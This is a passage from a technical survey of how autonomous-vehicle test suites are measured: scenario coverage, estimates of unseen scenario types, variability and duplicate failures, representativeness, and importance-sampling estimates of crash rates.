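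Many corner cases are faults of this kind. The icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway combines four conditions. A three-way array must include every combination of three of them, but it might not include all four together. Whatever the value of t, the array covers only the values the tester listed, so it can miss a fault that appears between two listed distances.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

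*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) defines situation coverage as the proportion of all possible situations that the tests have included. A situation is a starting state with rules for what can happen next, so other road users can still react to the ego vehicle.

In an experiment by Hawkins and Alexander, a simulated car had to find a target on a small road network. They described each map by three distances: from the start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. They divided each distance into six levels, which gave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. One program generated 20,000 maps and ran only those that fell into a cell that was still empty. It filled about 170 cells, or 80%. A second program had the same computing time and ran every random map it generated. It ran 218 maps on average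 but filled only 78 cells, or 36%.

The researchers had planted seven faults in the car's software. The program with more than twice the coverage was only very slightly better at finding them. This is weak evidence against coverage in general, because the researchers had picked faults that were easy to trigger and distances that were easy to measure. They expect situation coverage to be more useful for mature software, which no longer has the easy faults. But the experiment shows that filling cells helps little if the cells have little to do with what makes the software fail.

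Coverage can fall even as tests become more useful. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) compared simulated pedestrians that stepped into the road at random with others that took account of the approaching car. When there were only a few pedestrians, those with more decision-making ability produced more tests in which the car faced a collision it could still avoid. They also produced lower situation coverage, partly because each test ended as soon as the car faced such a collision.

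Zhao and colleagues object more generally that even 100% coverage on some criterion leaves the remaining risk unknown, because coverage measures which parts of the space the tests have reached, not how often the vehicle will fail there. Coverage alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to stop testing.

### Covering the domain and covering the data

Many testers draw their scenarios from recorded driving and sort them into categories, such as "another vehicle cuts in". *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) explains that one advantage of categories is that they can be counted, whereas the scenarios within them vary continuously. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) distinguish two types of coverage. Type I coverage is how much of the operational design domain the recorded scenarios cover,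 and Type II coverage is how much of the driving data the categories cover.

For Type I, the tester turns the description of the domain into tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane right", and attaches them to the scenarios. Let N(L, C) be the number of recorded scenarios in category C that have tag L, and let n be the number the tester wants for each pairing of tag and category. Then

Coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

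where the sum runs over all the pairings. Extra examples of a common pairing don't make up for a shortage elsewhere, because each pairing counts for at most n.

De Gelder and colleagues tried this on highD, a set of drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. Their 18 tags and 10 categories make 180 pairings. In the rarest pairing, which occurred 12 times, the ego vehicle changed lanes with another vehicle behind it in the next lane, while a nearby vehicle changed lanes to the right. Coverage was therefore 100% for n = 10, but for n = 100 that pairing reached only 12% of its target.

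The simplest Type II measure is the share of recorded moments at which at least one catalogued scenario is under way. The ten categories covered about 75% of moments. In the rest, either no vehicle was doing anything the catalogue described or there was no other vehicle. Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", raised the figure to 100%.

De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that 100% coverage can be too easy to reach. Two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would cover every moment but describe almost nothing. False detections of scenarios also raise the score. A stricter measure counts the vehicles near the ego vehicle that play a main part in some scenario. On the highD dataset, it reached 100% only for vehicles ahead in the same lane and within 10 m.

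Adding categories tends to raise Type II coverage, but it can lower Type I coverage, because each rare category creates new pairings that the data may not fill. A situation missing from both the tags and the recordings affects neither score. For example, the highD data contain only cars and trucks, so a catalogue can cover every moment of the data without including pedestrians.

Measuring coverage against a list made independently of the recordings avoids some of this dependence on the data. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) checks recorded drives against 95 types of conflict from a large American study of human drivers. This can show, for example, that the recordings contain no head-on conflicts. But the list was made to describe conflicts involving human drivers, and an autonomous vehicle may fail in other situations.

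Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, apply a Type I measure to the training data of a driving system and label a scene "unknown" if it fits none of their nine patterns. This exposes gaps in a catalogue with little effort. It still misses a strange object on an ordinary road, because the scene fits the pattern "ego vehicle driving on straight road".

### Estimating what has not appeared

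Statistics can help testers estimate how many encounters they need to record to see a category that exists in traffic but has not yet appeared in their data. By the rule of three, if a category accounts for one encounter in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, extend this to a whole catalogue. They treat it as a coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector has to buy to get every picture in a set. The method has four steps:

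1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate how often each type occurs.
2. Add a hypothetical undiscovered type with an assumed frequency, and scale the other frequencies down so that they still add up to 1.
3. Draw scenarios at random in a simulation until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the repetitions.

If the tester has recorded more scenarios than this without finding a new type, the recordings are probably not missing any type as common as the assumed one.

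With 15 invented motorway types and a hypothetical type that occurs once in 10,000 encounters, 29,966 encounters were needed. With 45 types, the figure was 30,312. The number of types has little effect here because the known types are all much more common than the hypothetical one, which accounts for nearly all of the wait. An invented set of city types needed 47,876 encounters because many of its types were almost as rare as the hypothetical one, and any of them could be the last to appear.

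The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent, but a vehicle on one trip meets similar traffic in the same weather. It also assumes that the data come from everywhere the vehicle will drive. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios specific to mountains. They also admit that anyone can invent another scenario type by adding a new object, such as a kangaroo.

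Another limit is that the result applies to each missing type separately. Suppose that 500 rare types each occur once in 100,000 encounters. After 50,000 encounters, about 300 of them will still be missing. No type as common as one in 10,000 would be missing, but the missing types together would make up 0.3% of encounters, or about one in 330.

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, deals with the missing types together. If n is the number of encounters and f₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once, then

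probability that the next encounter is of an unseen type ≈ f₁/n

If a tester has recorded 1,000 encounters and 20 types have occurred once each, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 20/1,000, or 2%. This is because 20 of the 1,000 encounters are of a type that does not appear among the other 999, so each would have been new if it had come last. In the example with 500 rare types, about 152 would have occurred exactly once after 50,000 encounters, and 152/50,000 gives the correct 0.3%.

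The estimate is rough for small samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n. With 1,000 encounters, the typical error could therefore be as large as 2.5 percentage points, more than the 2% estimate itself. With 100,000 encounters, it would be at most 0.25 points.

Estimates of coverage also depend on how finely the tester divides the categories. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied a related quantity, the total probability of states that appear in the data fewer than some minimum number of times. They used data from wearable motion sensors, not from driving. Describing each recording only by its activity gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. As the number of states grew, so did the share of probability in states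 with too few examples. In a still finer description, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. In driving, a tester whose only categories were "motorway" and "not motorway" would soon have an estimate of zero for unseen types, while one who recorded every vehicle's exact position would find that every encounter was new.

### The same data, complete and incomplete

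Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, examined this effect on real motorway traffic. They took three-second scenarios from highD, each with the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. A neural network sorted 9,841 of them into categories that it had worked out for itself. The researchers repeated this with room for 64, 128 and 256 categories, and the network used all of them except three in the largest version. They then applied Hauer's method to each catalogue, and these are the numbers of scenarios needed at 95%:

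| Categories | New category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The 9,841 recorded scenarios are enough in only one case, when there are 64 categories and a new category is as common as one in 1,000. With 128 categories, they count as incomplete.

Roßberg and colleagues note that this contradicts the earlier finding that the number of types has little effect. Very small categories probably explain the difference. A category containing only one of the 9,841 scenarios has an estimated frequency of about one in 10,000, and seeing it again takes about 29,500 draws, close to the figure for 128 categories. Using fewer categories requires less data but groups less similar scenarios together, and the researchers have no reliable way to choose the best number.

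The figures are approximate because the researchers ran only 100,000 simulations, while their formula for the number needed gave trillions. They had also balanced the data so that keeping lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, which they are not on a motorway. "One in 1,000" therefore refers to these balanced scenarios, not to ordinary traffic.

A more basic problem is that the network assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, even if the scenario fits none of them. The hypothetical new category could therefore never appear, however much data the researchers collected. To use the method as a check, a tester would also need a rule for deciding when a scenario is too far from every category.

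### Dimensions missing from the list

Even with such a rule, Roßberg's network would receive only positions and speeds, so it could not distinguish a merge on ice with a low sun from any other merge with the same movements. The Good-Turing estimate has the same limitation, since a situation can count as new only if the tester's description distinguishes it from the old ones.

Corner cases often differ from ordinary driving in something the description leaves out. In the earlier examples, light haze made a detector miss a car, and a child in a yellow raincoat stood among reflected red lights. A list of parameters made beforehand would probably have included fog and pedestrians, but not faint haze or the colour of a coat. Schmidt and colleagues object to defining corner cases by example because a list doesn't extend to cases that nobody has seen, and the same objection applies to a list of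 parameters.

Testers can add each new dimension once they discover it, but doing so changes all the earlier coverage figures. Suppose they had run all 15,120 combinations in the pedestrian example in clear daylight. Adding five levels of haze and five heights of the sun would raise the number of combinations to 378,000 and reduce coverage from 100% to 4%.

Listing everything that can vary is still worthwhile. Hawkins and Alexander argue that this prompts analysts to think of more cases. They also expect analysts who define a space of situations to make different mistakes from the designers, so the tests may cover situations the designers overlooked. More data can also help, but *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* notes that full coverage may be impossible even with unlimited data, for instance if the collection method is inadequate.

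High coverage of corner cases would mean that the tests had reached most of the unusual situations in which a system might fail. To show this, a tester would need to know how many such situations exist, including those that depend on conditions nobody has thought to record. These methods measure the share of a list that the tests have reached, or estimate how many more entries of the same kind the list should have, so they don't provide that total.

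## Measuring variability

Variability is how much the test cases in a set differ from one another in ways that matter to the system. Testers measure it by comparing the tests with one another. They don't need a list of the situations that could occur, as they would to measure coverage, so the method also works for corner cases that nobody had listed. But variability doesn't measure how much of the operational design domain the tests have reached. For example, a hundred motorway tests may all differ and still include no pedestrians.

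Many testers want more varied corner cases than they have. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* surveyed 100 people who test driving systems, 59% of them at research institutes, and sent some of them open-ended questions, including why current approaches could not meet their testing requirements. The most common problem was a lack of diverse corner cases, mentioned in 58.9% of the follow-up responses. That percentage fits 43 of 73 responses, but the paper reports only 27 people in the follow-up, so some of them probably answered several questions. Because the questions asked about shortcomings, 58.9% is not the share of all testers who consider variety inadequate.

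The respondents' examples show why variety is hard to judge. One wanted the black animal on a foggy night described earlier, and another wanted pedestrians suddenly crossing in a blizzard. These scenes look different, but the planning software has much the same task in both, braking for something the sensors detected late. The perception software might miss the animal because it was trained on few images of animals, and the pedestrians because snow disturbs the lidar. The scenes could therefore count as two different tests of perception but only one test of planning.

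### Distances between test cases

The simplest measure treats each test case as a list of numbers and calculates the distance between two lists. If a_i and b_i are the values of parameter i in cases A and B, and r_i is the range of that parameter, then

d(A, B) = √( Σ ((a_i − b_i)/r_i)² )

Dividing the difference in each parameter by that parameter's range stops a parameter in metres from outweighing one in seconds. The average distance over all pairs gives a variability score for the whole set.

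This distance can be a poor guide to what the vehicle does. In one series of merges in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Autoware started from a standstill with a stationary car 20 m beyond the merge point. It waited when the approaching car was 80 m or 200 m away, pulled out and hit the other car at 205 m, and merged safely at 210 m. The distances ranged up to 320 m, so the cases at 80 m and 200 m are 120/320 = 0.375 apart, although Autoware waited in both. The cases at 200 m and 205 m are only 0.016 apart, even though the second ended in a collision.

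The average distance between pairs of tests can also rise when the tests become less varied. Suppose that 20 tests vary a single parameter, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the tester spaces them evenly, the average distance is 0.37. If ten tests are at 0 and ten are at 1, the average is 0.53, although the set contains only two different tests. Measuring how far each test is from its nearest neighbour avoids this problem, because the result is 0 for the second set and about 0.05 for the first.

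Testers can also compare trajectories, for instance by measuring the distance between a car's positions at the same moment in two runs and averaging it over time. But if a car travelling at 20 m/s makes the same manoeuvre one second later, its positions differ by about 20 m throughout. Dynamic time warping avoids this by stretching or compressing time until the two trajectories match as closely as possible. However, it can hide differences in timing, and a one-second difference in a merge may determine whether the cars collide.

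Another option is to compare what the ego vehicle does. *BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) uses the diversity of the vehicle's behaviour to guide its search for different kinds of violation. Such a measure would distinguish Autoware's waiting, crashing and merging, even though the test cases were almost identical. But it wouldn't show why the vehicle behaved as it did. A vehicle may brake in one run because it saw a pedestrian, and in another because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle.

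### Grouping similar failures

Clustering groups similar test cases or failures so that the tester can count the groups. *scenoRITA* uses it to remove duplicate violations. For each collision, the tool extracts eight features at the moment of first contact and passes them to DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm. DBSCAN forms a group wherever enough points lie within a chosen distance of one another, and leaves isolated points ungrouped.

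The number of groups depends on the chosen distance. Slight variations of one crash count as different failures if the distance is small, while unrelated crashes merge into one group if it is large. Isolated points also need attention, because a crash unlike all the others may be the most informative.

Even with a sensible distance measure, comparing features of the impact can separate failures that have the same cause. In another series of merges, Autoware started at 10 m/s with the approaching car 95 m away. When the stationary car was 15 to 60 m beyond the merge point, Autoware stopped at the merge point and the approaching car hit its side. When the stationary car was 65 to 80 m beyond the merge point, Autoware slowed down as it passed that point and the approaching car hit it from behind. Grouping these collisions by point of impact would probably produce two groups, but *Rigorous Simulation-based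 Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* attributes both kinds to insufficient acceleration, so one repair might prevent both.

Features recorded only at the moment of impact can't distinguish between crashes that look the same but have different causes. Two vehicles may hit the back of a stationary car at the same speed and angle, one because its camera missed the car and the other because its planner braked too late.

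### Counting distinct causes

A count of distinct causes is closer to what developers need than a count of crashes, and it can be much lower. Li and colleagues report that DoppelTest, the tool from the Doppelgänger study, generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents. Only 4 of the 52 were logically distinct.

Li and colleagues treat two test cases as equivalent if they differ only in objects that are irrelevant to the ego vehicle's driving policy. This criterion probably follows from how they build their merge tests, in which only the approaching vehicle and the vehicle ahead matter. A pedestrian on a distant pavement or a third car well behind the approaching one would then make no difference.

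DoppelTest's method of varying scenarios may explain many of the duplicates. It changes the vehicles, pedestrians or traffic lights, choosing among the three with equal probability, and can add or remove a vehicle or pedestrian. Huai and colleagues designed it this way to make scenarios more diverse. But if a scenario already ends in a crash, adding a pedestrian far from the conflict produces a new scenario with the same crash.

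Duplicates also distort failure rates. The raw rate is 52/330, or about 16%, but the corrected rate isn't 4/330, because the 278 scenarios without accidents may also contain duplicates. The tester would have to remove duplicates from both groups before calculating a rate, and few testers examine passing scenarios that closely.

Huai and colleagues counted categories of software bug and found eight, as mentioned earlier, while Li and colleagues counted distinct driving situations that led to accidents and found four. These counts don't contradict each other, because the same bug can cause crashes in several situations and one situation can expose several bugs.

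The equivalence also assumes that the system ignores irrelevant objects. LMDrive didn't, since an extra car behind the approaching one changed its decision. A tester can check the assumption by removing the supposedly irrelevant objects and rerunning the test. If the crash disappears, the objects mattered to that system and the test was not a duplicate.

Other duplicates come from recording or from the choice of tests. The Carla Leaderboard may record one accident several times if the vehicles stay in contact, so Li and colleagues counted each accident once. In one of its benchmarks, MILE still had 69 accidents in deliberately difficult test cases, 55 of them in one type of case, where a pedestrian or cyclist crosses the road. Those 55 may have one cause or several. The total mainly reflects how often the benchmark included such crossings and how badly MILE handled them.

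Engineers have to find causes before they can count them. One respondent to the practitioner survey complained that whole-system tests show the outcome easily but make it hard to find which part failed. Finding the cause is even harder in an end-to-end neural network, which has no separate planning module to trace a failure to. The count also depends on how broadly the engineer describes each cause. "Accelerates too weakly" might be one cause or several, depending on what the engineer has to change to fix it.

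### Comparing descriptions

Scenarios written by language models come with text descriptions, which a program can compare without running the scenarios. *ReGen* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two such measures. One converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how similar the embeddings are. The other, Self-BLEU, measures how many word sequences each description shares with the others in the set. Both diversity scores are 1 minus the similarity, so higher scores mean more variety.

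ReGen starts from something the ego vehicle does, such as changing lanes, and asks a language model what could have caused it. The answers might be an ambulance behind, a slow truck ahead or debris on the road. The tool then builds each situation in the simulator. ChatScene, the main tool for comparison, gives a language model a few examples and asks for dangerous scenarios. These are some of the scores:

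| Source of the descriptions | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU diversity |
|---|---|---|
| ReGen | 0.227 | 0.738 |
| ChatScene | 0.121 | 0.295 |
| Language model with a single prompt, high randomness | 0.177 | 0.781 |
| Language model with a single prompt, low randomness | 0.149 | 0.414 |
| GPT-3.5 with a single prompt | 0.151 | 0.095 |
| Scenarios based on a US typology of crashes | 0.138 | 0.435 |

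ReGen scored well above ChatScene on both measures. A single prompt with high randomness scored slightly higher than ReGen on Self-BLEU, although the paper says ReGen beat every alternative on both measures. GPT-3.5 ranks above ChatScene by embedding but far below it by Self-BLEU.

The scenarios based on the crash typology are a useful check on the embedding measure, because a typology is designed to separate different kinds of crash. They scored as less varied than any of the single-prompt sets, possibly because a typology describes every crash in the same dry vocabulary, while a language model adds details. A tester who rewards textual variety may therefore get more varied descriptions of fewer kinds of crash.

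In a separate comparison, Nguyen and colleagues used the same adversarial behaviours as ChatScene but changed the surroundings and the reasons for them. They then measured how often the scenarios led to a collision:

| Situation | ReGen | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle while driving straight | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Obstacle while turning | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Lane change | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Passing a vehicle | 0.77 | 0.79 |

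The collision rate differs by more than 0.02 only in the turning scenarios. Nguyen and colleagues report that some of their scenes were harder, for instance because the vehicle had to steer further to avoid a group of pedestrians than a single one. In the other three situations, the extra variety barely changed the collision rate. The crashes might still have had more varied causes, but the collision rate doesn't measure this.

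Small changes in wording can matter more than large ones. "The car ahead stops with its brake lights on" and "The car ahead stops with its brake lights off" would be almost identical by both text measures because they share nearly all their words. However, a system that relies on the lights may pass in the first scene and crash in the second. Nguyen and colleagues generate such pairs to find out whether a model judges the other car's speed from its movement or relies on the lights.

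### Why generators repeat themselves

A search or learned generator tends to produce the same easy failure repeatedly because its score doesn't reward finding different ones. An evolutionary search keeps the most dangerous scenarios and combines them, so after a few rounds most of the remaining scenarios may descend from the same early near miss. Once these scenarios cause crashes, a score based on distance can't improve any further, and the results fill with slight variations of the same crash.

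Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Suppose a sharp cut-in causes a crash in 90% of runs, and braking hard in front of the ego vehicle causes one in 30%. With a reward of 1 per crash, always cutting in gives an average reward of 0.9, while alternating between the two gives 0.6. Training therefore favours the cut-in, even if braking would reveal a different fault.

Language models can also produce repetitive scenarios. When words were chosen less randomly, the Self-BLEU diversity of the single-prompt scenarios in the table above fell from 0.781 to 0.414. According to Nguyen and colleagues, ChatScene mostly generated scenes in which something crosses in front of the ego vehicle. More randomness makes the wording more varied, but the model may still repeat the same few ideas.

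One remedy is a novelty reward. The tester stores the scenarios already found and scores each new one on its danger plus its distance from the nearest stored ones. After the first cut-in crash, similar cut-ins score lower, which steers the search towards other scenarios. The tester has to balance the two parts of the score, since too much weight on novelty produces strange but harmless scenes. The distance measure also matters, because if it includes the colour of the buildings, a scenario can score as novel when only that colour has changed.

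Quality-diversity search replaces the single list of best scenarios with a grid. For example, the tester might divide scenarios by the ego vehicle's speed and by the type of manoeuvre. The search then works as follows:

1. It runs some random scenarios and places each in its cell of the grid.
2. It picks a scenario from any occupied cell, changes it slightly and runs the new version.
3. It finds the cell that the new version belongs to, and keeps it if the cell is empty or if it is more dangerous than the scenario already there.
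4. It repeats this until the available computing time runs out.

More dangerous cut-ins can't replace a roundabout scenario, because it has its own cell. That scenario may later develop into a crash that an ordinary search would have missed by discarding the scenario early.

But quality-diversity search guarantees variety only along the axes that the tester has chosen, so different cells can contain failures with the same cause. In the series of merges from a standstill, Autoware had 11 collisions, and in each, it began to pull out just as the approaching car reached the merge point. The stationary car was anywhere from 10 to 320 m beyond that point. If one axis of the grid divided this distance into eight bands of 40 m, the same failure would appear in all eight. If two different faults fell in one cell, the search would discard the less dangerous one.

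### Which differences matter

There seems to be no accepted way to choose those axes, or to weight the parameters in a distance. Ideally, two test cases would count as different if the system could pass one and fail the other, or fail them for different reasons. But a tester can find this out only by running both and diagnosing any failures, and the result applies only to that system.

Another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests measuring how much the correct response varies across a set of tests. They asked three vision-language models from 2024 to choose an action in 30 driving sequences from ReGen and 30 from each of two existing datasets, DriveCoT and DriveLM. The models chose correctly in 50% to 63% of the ReGen sequences and in 77% to 90% of the others. They often chose to slow down by default, which suited the DriveCoT scenes, where obstacles appeared directly ahead, but was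 wrong when the vehicle should have changed lanes to avoid debris or overtake. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap to ReGen's greater diversity, although its scenes may also have been harder in other ways. In any case, if nearly all the tests in a set call for braking, a model that always brakes can score about as well as one that understands the scene.

Even a good choice of differences can become outdated. If an update makes the vehicle measure the speed of the car ahead by radar, the scenes with and without brake lights may become duplicates. If another update replaces a rule-based planner with a neural network that, like LMDrive, reacts to irrelevant cars, scenarios that had been duplicates may need separate tests. It would then be unsafe to discard the 48 repeated accidents from DoppelTest. A tester can count duplicates once when reporting results but keep all the scenarios and run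 them again after each update to see whether the system still responds to them in the same way.

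## Measuring representativeness

Representativeness is how closely a set of tests, or the weights attached to them, matches the situations and frequencies of real traffic. A set of corner cases can't match these directly, because testers choose corner cases for being unlike ordinary traffic. For example, half the tests in a set might contain a sharp cut-in when only one real encounter in 10,000 does.

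Testers can address this in two ways. They can weight each test by how often its situation occurs on the road, so that a crash in a very rare situation adds little to the estimated crash rate. Or they can compare their rare cases only with the rare situations that vehicles meet on the road, leaving out ordinary traffic. Both methods require data on how often rare situations occur.

### Distances between distributions

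The most direct check sorts real encounters and tests into the same categories and compares the shares. If p_k is the share of real encounters in category k and q_k is the share of tests, the total variation distance is

D_TV = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no category in common. For example, if 5% of real driving but 50% of the tests are on wet roads, the distance is (0.45 + 0.45)/2 = 0.45.

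The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both sets of shares with their average, m_k = (p_k + q_k)/2:

D_JS = ½ Σ p_k log₂(p_k/m_k) + ½ Σ q_k log₂(q_k/m_k)

With logarithms to base 2, it also runs from 0 to 1. For the wet roads it is 0.21.

Both measures barely change when a suite omits a rare category. A suite that matches real traffic exactly, except that it omits one category with a probability of 0.0001, has a total variation distance of 0.0001 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.00005, which are almost perfect scores. A suite that takes half of its tests from that category and otherwise follows traffic has a total variation distance of 0.4999. If all corner cases together made up 0.5% of real encounters, a suite without any of them would still have a total variation distance of only 0.005.

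### When the real frequencies are uncertain

To use the formulas, the tester must also know p_k. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) argue that testers have to infer these frequencies from data that may be sparse, biased or out of date. They therefore express the distance as an interval.

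The analyst starts with a prior estimate y of how common a category is, based on traffic surveys, weather records or expert opinion. The strength s of this estimate is the number of real observations it is worth. If c of n recorded encounters then fall into the category, the updated estimate of its share is

(s × y + c)/(s + n)

Analysts rarely know how much trust the prior deserves, so they calculate the result for the lowest and highest plausible s.

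The paper's example has five factors with two values each (weather, road type, time of day, traffic density and speed), which gives 2⁵ = 32 categories. The suite contains 1,600 synthetic scenarios and deliberately favours difficult conditions, for instance by giving adverse weather 1.4 times its usual weight. For values of s from 5 to 20, the total variation distance is between 0.00114 and 0.00452, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most 0.00004. The researchers conclude that the suite is highly representative, with a mismatch below 0.5%.

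That conclusion is probably an artefact of the example. The paper describes no separate field data, and the suite's own 1,600 counts seem to have been used instead. The estimate of real traffic would then combine those 1,600 counts with a prior worth only 5 to 20, so it would closely resemble the suite. The reported distances fit this explanation because they grow in proportion to s/(s + 1,600), where s is the weight of the prior. The distance between the suite and the prior itself is about 0.11 when calculated from the published weights, but about 0.37 when inferred from the published results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave the problem of suites and field estimates that share data to future work.

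The interval is still useful, but a narrow one can hide large uncertainty about rare categories. Suppose the prior gives a category a share of one in 1,000 and the category never appears in 1,000 recorded encounters. The updated share is about 5 per million with s = 5 and about 20 per million with s = 20. This fourfold difference hardly changes either distance, but any crash rate that depends on the category would also differ by a factor of four.

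### Weighting the rare tests

Importance sampling is the standard way to estimate a crash rate from tests that over-represent dangerous situations. Each test gets a weight:

weight = probability of the situation in traffic / probability of the situation in the tests

The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the tests that ended in a crash, divided by the number of tests.

Suppose that a sharp cut-in occurs in 1 of 10,000 real encounters. A tester runs 1,000 tests, of which 500 contain the cut-in, and 30 of those 500 end in a crash. The raw crash rate is 3%. The weight of each cut-in test is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the weighted rate is

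30 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.000006

or 6 crashes per million encounters. A tester who sampled encounters as they occur in traffic would need about 5 million of them to see 500 cut-ins.

With 30 crashes in 500 tests, the chance of a crash in a cut-in is between about 4% and 8.5%, at 95% confidence. This puts the weighted rate between about 4 and 8.5 per million encounters, and more tests would narrow the range. But if the cut-in actually occurs in 3 of 10,000 encounters, the weighted rate triples to 18 per million. More tests would not reveal this error, because they don't measure how often cut-ins occur.

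The frequency can easily be that uncertain. If the tester's figure of one in 10,000 comes from 5 cut-ins in 50,000 recorded encounters, the true value could plausibly be between 0.3 and 2.3 in 10,000. The crash rate would then be between about 2 and 14 per million, even if the tester knew the exact chance of a crash in a cut-in.

None of the other 500 tests, which contain ordinary encounters, ended in a crash, but by the rule of three this shows only that the crash rate in such encounters is below about 0.6%, or 6,000 per million. Each of these tests has a weight of about 2, so a single crash among them would have raised the estimate from 6 to about 2,000 per million. The estimate of 6 per million therefore measures only the contribution of cut-ins to the vehicle's overall crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and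 colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand.

Weights also can't make up for situations that the tests never include. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives a mathematical example with three separate failure regions. Adaptive sampling methods can easily miss the third region, which biases their estimate of the failure probability. If a vehicle crashes in cut-ins, in low sun and beside reflective trucks, a test program that found only the first two could produce a precise estimate of the crash rate that is much too low.

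### Estimating crash rates in simulated traffic

In simulated traffic, the surrounding vehicles act many times per run, and each altered action changes the weight. If P(u_k | s_k) is the probability that a real driver takes action u_k in state s_k, and q(u_k | s_k) is its probability in the test, the weight of a run is

W = ∏ P(u_k | s_k)/q(u_k | s_k)

If real drivers take an action in 1% of cases and the simulated driver takes it in 50%, the ratio is 0.02, and a run with two such actions has a weight of 0.0004.

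Multiplying many ratios can produce extreme weights. If the ratio is either ½ or 2 at each of 20 steps, the weights can range from about one millionth to one million, and a few runs with huge weights dominate the estimate. Liu, Wang and colleagues limit this problem by altering the traffic as little as possible. At each moment, their program scores every nearby vehicle by how likely its possible actions are and how likely each action is to cause a crash. It changes only the behaviour of the vehicle with the highest score, and only when some crash is possible. All other vehicles drive as the model of real traffic predicts.

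The approach goes back to 2023, when Feng and colleagues trained surrounding vehicles with reinforcement learning that skipped uneventful moments. *TeraSim* (2025), a simulation platform that builds on this work, reportedly estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than is possible with unmodified traffic.

The Michigan group also had to make its simulated drivers crash about as often as real ones. It gave each simulated driver a small chance of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles, then repeatedly adjusted the error probabilities until the simulated crashes matched crash records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 2.93 crashes per million miles for the simulated human drivers, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers say this confirms the simulation's fidelity. But they had tuned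 the simulation towards crash statistics, so the match is weak evidence that each rare situation occurs with the right frequency. They had no real-world data to compare with the simulation's traffic density, speeds and waiting times.

The group then tested Autoware, one of the open driving systems in the merging tests described earlier. In about 3,500 simulated laps of a test route, it had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, it would crash about 30 times in 10,000 miles of unmodified traffic, which is too often to show how well the method works when crashes are rare.

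Commercial systems are a harder test for sampling methods. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the first use of two learned sampling methods on a commercial self-driving truck system. The methods found failures where ordinary random testing had found none. Estimating a crash rate also requires knowing how often the conditions behind those failures occur.

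Other developers use subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of scenarios bring two vehicles within 2 seconds of a collision, 10% of those come within 1 second, and 10% of those end in a crash, the crash probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already used such techniques, but that the techniques were severely limited in scenarios with many parameters.

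### Ranking a scenario among its possible futures

A tester who compares rare cases only with other rare cases still has to say how rare each one is. Surrogate measures don't provide this by themselves, because a one-second gap between vehicles is fairly tight in light traffic but unremarkable in heavy traffic. In recordings of German motorways, the smallest post-encroachment time (the time between one vehicle leaving a stretch of road and another entering it) was one second or less in 32% of scenes with three to five vehicles and 61% of scenes with nine or more.

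Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How corner is a corner case?*, measure extremeness relative to the situation. They ask where a scenario ranks among the plausible futures of the same traffic history. Their program works in four steps:

1. It reads just under one second of recorded motion of the ego vehicle and the vehicles around it.
2. A neural network trained on real driving estimates how the smallest post-encroachment time over the next seven seconds would be distributed if traffic developed naturally.
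3. The tester requests a percentile p, and the program looks up the corresponding time.
4. A generative model creates the movements of all the vehicles and steers them towards that time.

If F_H is the estimated distribution for history H, the target in the third step is

q_H(p) = F_H⁻¹(1 − p)

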